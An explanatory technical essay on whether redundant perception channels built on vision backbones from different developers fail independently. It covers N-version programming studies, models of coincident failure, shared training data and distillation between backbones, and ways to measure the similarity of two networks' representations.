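# Are perception backbones from different developers really diverse? Convergent representations and shared errors

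## Why build two perception channels on backbones from two developers?

In a driverless car or a mobile robot, perception turns raw sensor data into a list of nearby objects, such as a van ahead or a pedestrian at the kerb. The machine plans its steering and braking from that list, so a missing entry can be fatal. Designers of safety-critical systems therefore often run two perception channels at once as a safeguard. Each channel is a complete path from sensor data to a list of detected objects.

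A camera channel usually has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is a large neural network that turns an image into features, a long list of numbers that captures what the image contains. It is called "pretrained" because its developer has already trained it on an enormous collection of images. The head is a much smaller network that turns the features into labelled boxes, and the vehicle maker trains it on its own road scenes. Training a backbone from scratch takes far more images and computing than training a head, so the maker has good reason to take the backbone from an outside organisation such as Meta or Google. A maker who wants two channels that differ can then simply use backbones from two developers. Buyers call this vendor diversity, but developer diversity is a better name because what matters is who made the network, not who sold it.

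Suppose a car has two forward cameras, each feeding its own perception channel, A or B, and brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian. If A misses a pedestrian and B detects them, the car brakes and logs the disagreement for an engineer to find. If both miss, the car neither brakes nor logs a disagreement. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, define the failure of a redundant perception system as all its networks being wrong at the same time. The joint failure rate is the share of inputs on which that happens. A second channel is worth adding only if the joint failure rate is far below the failure rate of either channel alone.

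### What independence would be worth

Suppose each channel misses the pedestrian in 1% of images. If the misses are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by A doesn't change the probability of a miss by B, both miss the pedestrian in 0.01% of images (1% × 1%).

Engineers have used this multiplication to support large claims. In the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) proposed one channel using only cameras and another using radar and lidar (ranging by laser), each averaging 10,000 hours between safety-relevant failures. Multiplying the hourly failure probabilities gives 100 million hours for the pair. Weast estimated that a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000 hours within a few months, whereas no fleet could demonstrate the larger figure directly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) starts from a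 target of one accident caused by a sensing error per billion hours. Checking that target directly would mean recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year, so the paper relies instead on sensing subsystems whose errors are approximately independent.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that a tester who observes no failures still needs about 3/p test cases to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Showing that the two cameras jointly miss fewer than one pedestrian in a million therefore takes about three million images. If the channels are independent, the tester need only show that each one misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand, which takes about 3,700 images per channel. This is slightly more than 3/p because two claims must now hold together. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes setting a laxer target for each channel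 as an option for validation planning when one working channel is enough for safety.

Weast's two channels at least use different physics. Fog that blinds a camera does not affect radar in the same way. When both channels use cameras, bad light affects both, so nearly all the independence would have to come from the networks.

### Why a copy is not enough

Even a second channel that is an exact copy of the first protects against random hardware faults, such as a failed memory chip, a corroded connector or a lens cracked by a stone. These faults mostly affect one unit at a time, so the other copy usually keeps working.

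A systematic fault is a flaw in the design. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that such faults are called systematic because a program that has failed once on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Such inputs still turn up by chance, so systematic failures have a probability too. A trained network with fixed weights behaves the same way. If channel A misses people in dark coats against a dark hedge, an exact copy given the same image misses the same people. When two or more channels fail through one shared cause, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure.

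Copies give some protection even here, provided that their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, on which two loosely synchronised copies of the software survived 82% of software-caused failures, because the combination of conditions that triggered a failure seldom arose on both machines. They also cite an experiment that re-ran failing programs on slightly altered inputs, in which the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Two cameras mounted a metre apart get a little of this benefit, but it will not help much against a weakness that covers a whole class of scenes.

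The usual remedy is to design the second channel differently. *Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, is guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems. It recommends diversity for vehicles with learned components and gives the example of sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels. In the same passage, the writers warn against assuming that failures are independent and ask for experimental data on their correlation where possible. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao (2026) proposes measures for choosing sets of detectors whose errors complement one another, and tries them on a vehicle in a driving simulator.

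### The software precedent

The "N-version" in that title comes from N-version programming, an older way to protect software against its own design faults. Several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. Two versions that disagree can't produce a majority, but their disagreement can still trigger a safe response. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a lasting difference between their outputs disconnected the system. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it judged that keeping teams apart would also restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

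The reliability argument for the method rested on the product rule. Some advocates even argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, since voting would make up the difference. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists, which is somewhat like downloading two backbones.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested the assumption that separately developed programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all to one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own acceptance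 test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from those of a trusted reference version.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

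The comparison between the universities matters most to a buyer who hopes that backbones from different developers will fail on different inputs. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those inputs too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of such coincidences would have been 0.3. The students had not copied from one another. Four of them had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others had tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot the case of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from an unclear specification; some parts of the problem were simply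 harder for everyone.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had acknowledged from the start that the experiment covered only one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written mostly by inexperienced programmers. Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that two-out-of-three voting systems built from the 27 programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some of these systems were less reliable than some single programs.

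Forty years later, the programmers can be language models from competing companies, which makes the experiment much more relevant to the question of developers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models in total. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 predicted under independence. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failure records were identical in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same coding system and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different ones, so using different systems helped only a little. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them. Voting still cut the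 mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and only 24% when all five programs came from one model. Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, where a safeguard is most likely to matter.

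### Why separate work still produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They consider the population of all programs that programmers might write to a specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of that population that fails on x. In this model, independent development means drawing two programs at random from the population, with neither draw influencing the other.

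Fix one input. The chance that both programs fail on it is θ(x) times θ(x), or θ(x)², so on any given input their failures are independent. In operation, however, nobody knows which input comes next. The joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs that may arrive, each weighted by how often it arrives. Writing E for that average, and using the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², gives

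joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the product rule, the mean failure rate multiplied by itself. Its error is the variance of difficulty. Since a variance is never negative, the product rule is either too optimistic or exact, and it is exact only when all inputs that occur are equally difficult.

The two-camera example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 90% of images are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001 for each channel, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.091. Each channel then fails on 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01 of all images, the 1% assumed earlier. Both fail on 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.000829, or about 0.083%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. In a million images with a pedestrian, both channels would miss the pedestrian in 829, rather than the 100 calculated with the product rule.

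The two channels in this example don't influence each other. They fail together because the same images are hard for both. When channel A misses, the image is hard 91% of the time, so the chance that channel B also misses rises from 1% to 8.3%. The correlation between the two channels' errors is only about 0.07. Because failures are rare, that is enough to make joint failures about eight times as common as they would be if the errors were independent, even though a correlation this small would be considered negligible in other fields.

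For the same reason, adding channels helps less than expected. In one population of versions that Eckhardt and Lee constructed, the average failure probability was 0.0002. If the versions failed independently, a system would need five of them voting to bring its failure probability below one in a billion. With varying difficulty taken into account, it would need seventeen.

### When different methods do better

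Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from one population, as if every team worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the versions come from deliberately different methods, each method has a difficulty function of its own, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

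The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

The cameras can illustrate this if both failure rates stay at 1%, each channel has its own hard 10% of images, and only the overlap between the two hard sets changes.

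| Share of A's hard images that are also hard for B | Both channels miss | Relative to independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.083% | 8.3 times |
| Half | 0.042% | 4.2 times |
| One in ten (chance overlap) | 0.010% | equal |
| None | 0.0019% | about one fifth |

Across most of the range, the two channels miss together more often than they would if they were independent, and even halving the overlap leaves four times as many joint misses as the product rule predicts. Each step down the table still reduces joint misses, and that part of the case for diversity is sound. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the bottom row can be reached. They note that the covariance was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative only in a rather contrived one, and they see no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They conclude that the dependence has to be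 measured.

They also warn that a very different second method can still make a poor partner if it is much less reliable. Suppose channel B's difficulty is unrelated to A's, but A misses 1% of pedestrians and B misses 10%. The joint failure rate is then 1% × 10% = 0.1%, worse than the 0.083% from two channels built by A's method. A buyer who accepts a clearly weaker backbone just to have a second developer may end up with a similarly worse joint failure rate.

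### From two programming teams to two backbones

It is not obvious which model fits two developers of vision backbones. If their methods are much the same, Eckhardt and Lee's model applies, and a change of developer is just another draw from the same population. If the methods differ in ways that change which images are hard, Littlewood and Miller's model applies. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, call it a common pitfall to mistake independent development for design diversity. They point out that in deep learning no engineer explicitly chooses how a network will tell a pedestrian from a post. That emerges from the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and two companies may independently settle on similar versions of all three.

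Before inferring that backbones from two developers will fail independently, we need to check their training inputs, their representations and their errors. The developers may have used the same web images, the same filters and even the same earlier models. A representation is the vector of numbers that a network assigns to an image, together with the pattern of distances among such vectors, and it may be similar in both backbones even if the developers shared no data. Two channels with similar representations could still miss different pedestrians, because each channel has a separately trained head that turns features into detections. Channels with dissimilar representations could also miss the same pedestrian if the image shows too little of the person for any network to detect.

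## What do backbones from different developers have in common?

Most developers of large vision backbones publish a technical report that describes the training images, how the developer selected them and any earlier models involved. A buyer can use these reports to reconstruct much of a backbone's lineage, meaning the earlier models, datasets and filters used to make it. Two backbones can share lineage in four ways. Both developers may collect images from the same web crawl. One developer may also select its images with the other's model, train its network to imitate the other's, or put the other's network into a product with a different name.

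### The main backbones

Nearly all current backbones are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small square patches and compute a vector for each. They differ more in their training objective, the task used to train them.

OpenAI's CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that learned from images with captions. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. OpenAI released the models but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train them, so the non-profit LAION built a public substitute, described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). Models trained on a 400-million-pair subset matched OpenAI's or came close. These open reproductions are called OpenCLIP models, after the software used to train them.

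Meta has two current backbone families. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps CLIP's objective and applies it to far more data. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses no captions. Its network receives different crops of one image, some with patches hidden, and learns to match the features produced by a slowly updated copy of itself. This training is called self-supervised because the images supply their own targets.

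Google's *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) draws on both traditions. It trains a model to match images to captions, adds a captioning task, and in the last fifth of training adds self-supervised losses like those of the DINO models. Apple's AIMv2, presented in *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (Fini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024), learns by predicting the next patch of an image and then the words of its caption.

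NVIDIA's C-RADIO models learn by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs or features of a teacher network. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the January 2026 version. *RADIO1D* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor from July that has the same teachers and compresses an image into a shorter sequence of vectors.

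| Backbone (developer) | Training data | Filtering | Objective | Architecture (parameters) | Other models involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 400 million image-text pairs, private | By text | Image-text matching | Vision transformer (largest about 0.3 billion) | None |
| OpenCLIP (open reproductions) | LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public | CLIP similarity score | Image-text matching | Vision transformer (several sizes) | OpenAI's CLIP selected the data |
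| DINOv3 (Meta) | 1.7 billion images out of 17 billion from Instagram, plus retrieved images and public datasets | Clustering and retrieval by image features | Self-supervised, no text | Vision transformer (6.7 billion), with smaller students | DINOv2 supplied the features for clustering |
| Perception Encoder (Meta) | 5.4 billion public image-text pairs, 22 million videos | By text, with the MetaCLIP method | Image-text matching | Vision transformer (up to 1.9 billion) | SAM 2 as a teacher of the spatial version |
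| SigLIP 2 (Google) | WebLI: 10 billion images, 12 billion texts, private | Filters against social bias; 90% of pairs from English pages | Image-text matching, captioning, self-supervised losses | Vision transformer (0.09 to about 1.2 billion) | A larger SigLIP 2 selected data for the smallest |
| AIMv2 (Apple) | About 3 billion image-text pairs, partly private, plus synthetic captions | A filtering network for the largest part | Prediction of the next patch and word | Vision transformer (0.3 to 2.7 billion) | A captioning model wrote the synthetic captions |
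| C-RADIOv4 (NVIDIA) | For RADIO1D, about 172 million samples from DataComp-1B | Royalty-free images only | Reproduction of teachers' features | Vision transformer (0.4 and 0.6 billion) | SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3 as teachers |

A buyer will find almost no diversity in the architecture column. The objectives differ more. The data columns look different, but the images come from similar sources.

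### Images from the same crawl

A team that wants billions of captioned images can start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of around 3 billion pages about once a month. Schuhmann and colleagues searched the code of these pages for images with alt-text, a written description attached to the image. They downloaded the images from the listed addresses, dropped very small files and very short texts, and filtered the rest. Another team starting from the same snapshots will find the same image addresses.

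Several developers have trained backbones on data from Common Crawl. NVIDIA trained RADIO1D on images from DataComp-1B, a filtered version of the pool of Common Crawl image-text pairs offered by *DataComp* (2023). *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports that its MetaCLIP data came from 15 Common Crawl snapshots. Meta also used the MetaCLIP method to select data for Perception Encoder. Common Crawl is a likely source for that data too, but this is unconfirmed because Bolya and colleagues describe the source only as publicly available pairs.

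DINOv3 is the clearest exception, since its main pool of training images comes from public Instagram posts. But its developers also added public research datasets that any other developer can use, including ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and street scenes from Mapillary.

A buyer would want to know what share of one backbone's training images also occur in the other's. The nearest measurement is of repetition inside a single dataset. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) flagged roughly 700 million of LAION's 2.3 billion English image-text pairs as duplicates, and 91% of the flagged images really were duplicates. This shows that the same picture often sits at several web addresses, so two datasets with no address in common can still contain many of the same pictures.

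An engineer could search for near-copies across two public datasets in the same way. For AIMv2, this check could cover most of the training data, because Fini and colleagues drew 69% of their training samples from two public image collections, DFN-2B and COYO. The other 31% came from a private Apple collection. Outsiders cannot run the check for SigLIP 2, DINOv3 or CLIP, because Google has not released WebLI, Meta has not published its Instagram images, and OpenAI has never released CLIP's training set. Buyers therefore don't know how much the training data of these three models overlaps, and they cannot assume in a safety argument that the overlap is small.

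### One developer's model selects another's data

Schuhmann and colleagues used a small CLIP model from OpenAI to filter the images in LAION-5B, although OpenAI contributed none of them. For each image-text pair, they computed one vector for the image and one for the text. They then took the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. For other languages, they used a multilingual version of CLIP and removed pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion. LAION later removed links to suspected child abuse material, but this did not undo the selection by CLIP. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) gives the size of the cleaned version as about 5.5 billion pairs.

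Filtering training data with CLIP can pass CLIP's weaknesses on to a new network, even if the two share no weights. Suppose a web page shows a man in a dark coat against a dark hedge, with an accurate caption that mentions him. If CLIP fails to detect the man, it will score the image and caption as a poor match, and the filter may discard the pair. A network trained on the filtered data then never sees an example that could have taught it to recognize what CLIP misses. This effect is plausible, but its size needs to be measured, because most discarded pairs presumably had captions that really didn't fit, and the billions that remain must include many images of dark coats.

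MetaCLIP avoids this dependence because it selects pairs by their text alone. But Siméoni and colleagues note that it follows OpenAI's original procedure for collecting CLIP's data, so Perception Encoder's images were selected using a reconstruction of OpenAI's rules.

ImageNet influenced how both Meta and Apple selected training images. *DINOv2* (2023) shows in its composition table that about 112 million of the model's 142 million training images were ImageNet pictures or web pictures retrieved for their similarity to ImageNet. For DINOv3, Meta used DINOv2's features to sort the 17 billion Instagram images into clusters, then took a balanced sample across them. If DINOv2 gave wheelchair users and cyclists nearly the same features, both would land in one cluster, and the balancing would not ensure that enough wheelchair users were included. DINOv3 also spends 10% of its training steps on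 ImageNet alone. Apple's DFN-2B was selected by a filtering network that, as Tschannen and colleagues point out, was fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other standard research datasets, COCO and Flickr. Scenes that look nothing like these benchmarks could therefore be scarce in both developers' data, even if the two datasets shared no images.

### Distillation from other developers' models

Distillation creates a closer tie, because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's features. NVIDIA's C-RADIOv4 has three teachers: SigLIP 2 from Google, and DINOv3 and SAM 3 from Meta. SAM 3, which outlines objects named in a text query, uses a Perception Encoder as its backbone. C-RADIOv4 therefore draws directly on two other backbones in the table, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, and indirectly on a third, Perception Encoder.

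For each training image, every teacher computes a feature vector for each patch. The student computes its own vector z_i for patch i, and a small adapter network g_t converts it into the format of teacher t. With N patches, and z_i,t for the teacher's vector, training minimises

Σ_t λ_t × (1/N) Σ_i ‖g_t(z_i) − z_i,t‖²,

where λ_t sets the weight of each teacher. A similar term covers the vector that summarises the whole image. No human label enters this formula. If all three teachers give a person in a dark coat the features of a hedge, the student reaches the lowest loss by doing the same.

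Ranzinger and colleagues at NVIDIA have seen student models pick up their teachers' flaws. They report that SigLIP 2's features have "holes" along the image border and that one version of DINOv3 fairly often produces patches of strong noise. Without countermeasures, the student learns to reproduce such patterns in its own backbone. To prevent this, they shifted the student's and each teacher's view of the image by different random amounts, so that the student can't tell where in the teacher's frame a patch lies. This works against noise that is tied to a position, but it cannot remove mistakes about the content of the image, such as a misread pedestrian, because they move with the image.

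A student backbone still makes different errors from its teacher. In a public example for SAM 3, the query "person" failed to work properly. Ranzinger and colleagues reproduced the failure, replaced SAM 3's backbone with C-RADIOv4, and found that the same query worked. They suspect that a slight difference in features moved the result across a threshold. A second channel is meant to correct failures like this, although this is a single query in a demonstration. Some of the differences are new errors that the student adds. On a test of outlining objects from text queries, the larger C-RADIOv4 scored 45.9 against SAM 3's 47.3 on one set of mostly natural images, but 46.5 against 65.5 on sports equipment.

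This matters to vehicle makers because earlier RADIO models are already in use in autonomous vehicles. A maker that runs C-RADIOv4 in one channel and DINOv3 in the other is using models from two developers, NVIDIA and Meta, but C-RADIOv4 was trained with DINOv3 as a teacher. Two distilled backbones from different developers can also share teachers. *SigLino* (2025) presents another family of backbones with SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 as teachers, and *GRAFT* (2026) continues this line of multi-teacher models.

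Backbones with different architectures can also be derived from the same model. Meta distils its 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 into smaller vision transformers and into ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks. A buyer who chose one of each would have two backbones distilled from the same teacher.

The choice of teachers also shows which models specialists consider similar. C-RADIO's first version learned from a CLIP model trained on DFN data. NVIDIA dropped that teacher from C-RADIOv4 and kept SigLIP 2, partly because SigLIP 2 is more widely used and partly because its engineers judged the two to have similar representations and uses. They give no measurement of this similarity in their report, but evidently did not think keeping both would add much.

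### From cameras to lidar

Distillation can also link a camera channel to a lidar channel. Labelled lidar data are expensive, but a test car with both sensors records matching pairs of images and lidar scans as it drives. Engineers can use these pairs to pretrain a lidar network. They project each lidar point into the matching image, look up the feature that an image backbone computes there, and train the lidar network to produce the same feature from the point cloud alone. They then fine-tune the network on a smaller set of labelled scans.

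The finished lidar channel needs no camera and keeps the physical advantages of its sensor, so its laser can detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses in the dark. But the lidar network has learned the image backbone's way of grouping objects. If the backbone gives a person in a bulky costume almost the same features as a roadside statue, pretraining pushes the lidar network towards the same confusion, even when the laser measures the shape perfectly. Fine-tuning may correct this for objects that are common in the labelled scans, but it is less likely to do so for rare ones.

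This matters for arguments like Weast's, which multiply the failure rates of a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel because the sensors use different physics. If both channels' networks got their features from the same image backbone, multiplying the rates requires evidence that the networks fail independently, as well as the sensors.

### The same encoder under another name

The simplest form of sharing is when developers reuse someone else's backbone, as they often do in vision-language models. These models answer questions about images and usually consist of a vision backbone (here called an encoder), a language model and a small connector between them. Heinrich and colleagues list PaliGemma, Idefics2, Cambrian-1, NVILA and Qwen3-VL as models that use Google's SigLIP or SigLIP 2. PaliGemma is Google's own, but NVILA comes from NVIDIA and Qwen3-VL from Alibaba. NVIDIA's Nemotron VL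 models use a RADIO encoder instead, but RADIO encoders can also be trained on Google's models, as C-RADIOv4 is with SigLIP 2 as a teacher.

Further training can change a borrowed encoder considerably. Heinrich and colleagues compared C-RADIOv4 before and after fine-tuning inside a vision-language model. Before fine-tuning, neighbouring patches had strongly related features, much as in DINOv3. Afterwards, most of this spatial order was gone, and the features looked more like those of SigLIP 2. Fine-tuning may therefore have made products with the same encoder less alike, or products with different encoders more alike.

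A study from October 2026 shows how hard it is to trace a shared failure to a shared encoder. The researchers generated 3D objects from 10 to 15 coloured cubes and showed each object from two opposite sides. They tested sixteen vision-language models and 30 human volunteers on thirteen kinds of task, from counting the cubes to matching an object to its projection. The gap between humans and models was largest when they had to give the exact number of cubes of every colour, which humans did correctly in 93.3% of cases and the best model in 7.2%.

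Ten of the models belonged to two families, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Their language models and connectors differ, but their encoders share the basic design of SigLIP 2. Qwen3.5's encoder is close to the original, while Gemma 4's keeps the overall structure but changes several internal parts. The two families did well and badly on many of the same tasks.

| Task | Qwen3.5, average correct | Gemma 4, average correct |
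|---|---|---|
| Count the cubes of every colour | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| State exactly how two objects differ | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Judge whether a silhouette is symmetrical | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Count all the cubes | 33.1% | 24.3% |
| Count the visible floors | 64.1% | 51.8% |
| Detect a column above a given height | 70.4% | 79.7% |

The identical 58.0% scores are less striking than they look, because a model that always answered "no" would score the same. The first two rows suggest a common weakness in the encoders but do not establish one, because the researchers compared finished models and did not swap one encoder for another while holding the rest fixed. Models outside the two families also did very badly at counting by colour, so the task may be hard for current models whatever their encoder. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, its difficulty is close to 1 for the whole population, so any two models will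 fail together. The averages also do not show whether the two families failed on the same objects in the tasks where each succeeded some of the time.

For counting by colour, the researchers also found evidence that the encoder was not the cause. They froze the encoders and trained small networks on 800 objects to read the counts directly from the features. One such network design gave the exact count for 61.7% of new objects with the encoder of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and for 44.7% with that of the largest Gemma 4. The complete models had scored 3.0% and 4.0%. Training only Qwen's language model, without changing the encoder, raised its score from 3.0% to 68.6%. The encoders had captured much of the information, but the language models were not using it. A camera channel is also divided into a backbone and a head, so when two channels miss the same pedestrian, an engineer needs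 to test the features separately before concluding that a shared backbone is the cause.

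## How is the similarity of two networks' representations measured?

NVIDIA's engineers published no measurement to support their choice between similar teachers. To measure how similar two backbones are, an engineer can run the same images through both, record each backbone's feature vector for every image, and compute a similarity score from the two sets of vectors. Several such scores are in use, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks. Some are high even for networks that have nothing in common.

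### What a similarity score should leave out

An engineer cannot compare two backbones' features one by one. One backbone may produce 768 features per image and the other 1,024. Even if both produce the same number, the tenth feature of one need not correspond to the tenth feature of the other, because training starts from random weights and the order of the features is arbitrary. If the engineer swaps two features of a backbone and also swaps the weights that the head applies to them, the channel's detections stay the same. They also stay the same if the engineer rotates all the feature vectors about the origin and the head's first layer rotates them back.

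Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that rotating either network's features, or multiplying them all by the same number, should not change the similarity score. Reordering the features counts as a kind of rotation.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that the score should not be unaffected by every invertible linear map, such as an unequal stretching of the features, even though a head could undo any such map. First, once a network has at least as many features as there are test images, these maps can generally turn its features into those of any other network of the same width, so the score would be the same for every network. Second, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the features vary most, so a head trained on stretched features may end up different.

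### Centered kernel alignment

The score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed is linear CKA. Let X be a table of network A's features, with one row per image and one column per feature, and let Y be the same for network B. Subtract from each column its own mean, so that the features are centred on zero. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ᵀ exchanges rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. YᵀX holds one number for every pairing of a feature of A with a feature of B, and the number is large if the two features rise and fall together across the images. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

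Four images are enough to work through an example.

| Image | A's only feature | B's first feature | B's second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Car | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Truck | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A's feature separates people in the open from enclosed vehicles. B has the same feature and a second one that separates the smaller from the larger member of each pair. Every column already averages zero. XᵀX is the single number 4. YᵀX contains 4 and 0, so its squared norm is 16. YᵀY has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66. CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66) = 0.71.

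Rotating B's vectors clockwise by 45 degrees moves the pedestrian from (1, 1) to (√2, 0), the cyclist to (0, −√2), the car to (0, √2) and the truck to (−√2, 0). Neither of B's columns matches A's feature any more. But YᵀX now contains 2√2 and −2√2, whose squares again add up to 16, and YᵀY has not changed, so CKA is still 0.71.

To test the score, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks of identical design from different random starting weights. Each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method whose score stays the same under every invertible linear map, matched at most 10.6% correctly. On transformers, every measure they tried passed the test, so CKA's advantage is less clear for current backbones.

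Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the features vary most, so a buyer looking for diversity can't conclude from a low score that two backbones have learned different things. If B stored nine identical copies of its second feature, CKA would fall from 0.71 to 0.11, although B would contain the same information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push linear CKA towards zero.

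### Distances, neighbours and stitching

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare brain activity with computational models. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014), it describes a representation by the distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli. The score is the correlation between the two networks' lists of distances, often computed on ranks. In A, the distance is 0 between pedestrian and cyclist and between car and truck, and 2 for the other four pairs. In B, it is 2.83 for the two pairs that differ in both features and 2 for the rest. The correlation between these lists is 0.5. Rotating B does not change ordinary straight-line distances, but it can change the correlation distances that many RSA studies use.

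The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which images lie closest together, not on how far apart they are or how the other images are arranged. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to study whether networks converge. An engineer scales every feature vector to length 1, finds each image's k nearest other images in both networks (k is often 10), and counts how many the networks share. The score is the average count divided by k. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that if one network's distances are distorted relative to the other's but keep the same order, the neighbours match perfectly while CKA can still fall.

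Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's features. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, froze both, and trained only a simple linear layer between them. The stitching penalty is the extra error of the combined network compared with the intact network that supplied the late layers. A vehicle maker could run the equivalent test by connecting B's backbone to A's head through a small adapter. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them at a penalty of at most 5%, while CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They also note that adding 1,000 random, useless features to a network lowers its CKA with others but does not make it harder to stitch, since the linear layer can drop them.

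Stitching could mislead if the stitching layer learns the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by stitching in an untrained network, which gave a high penalty, especially at later layers. But in *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that in small convolutional networks, late layers of one network could often replace much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer sometimes finds a different representation that happens to work, instead of matching the receiving network's usual input. The penalty is also an average over images, so even a low penalty doesn't show which images the combined network gets wrong.

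In the four-image example, the same change can affect the measures differently. In the next table, only the size of B's second feature changes from row to row.

| Size of B's second feature relative to its first | CKA | RSA (on ranks) | Shared nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Penalty for stitching B into A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.5 on average, from ties | None |
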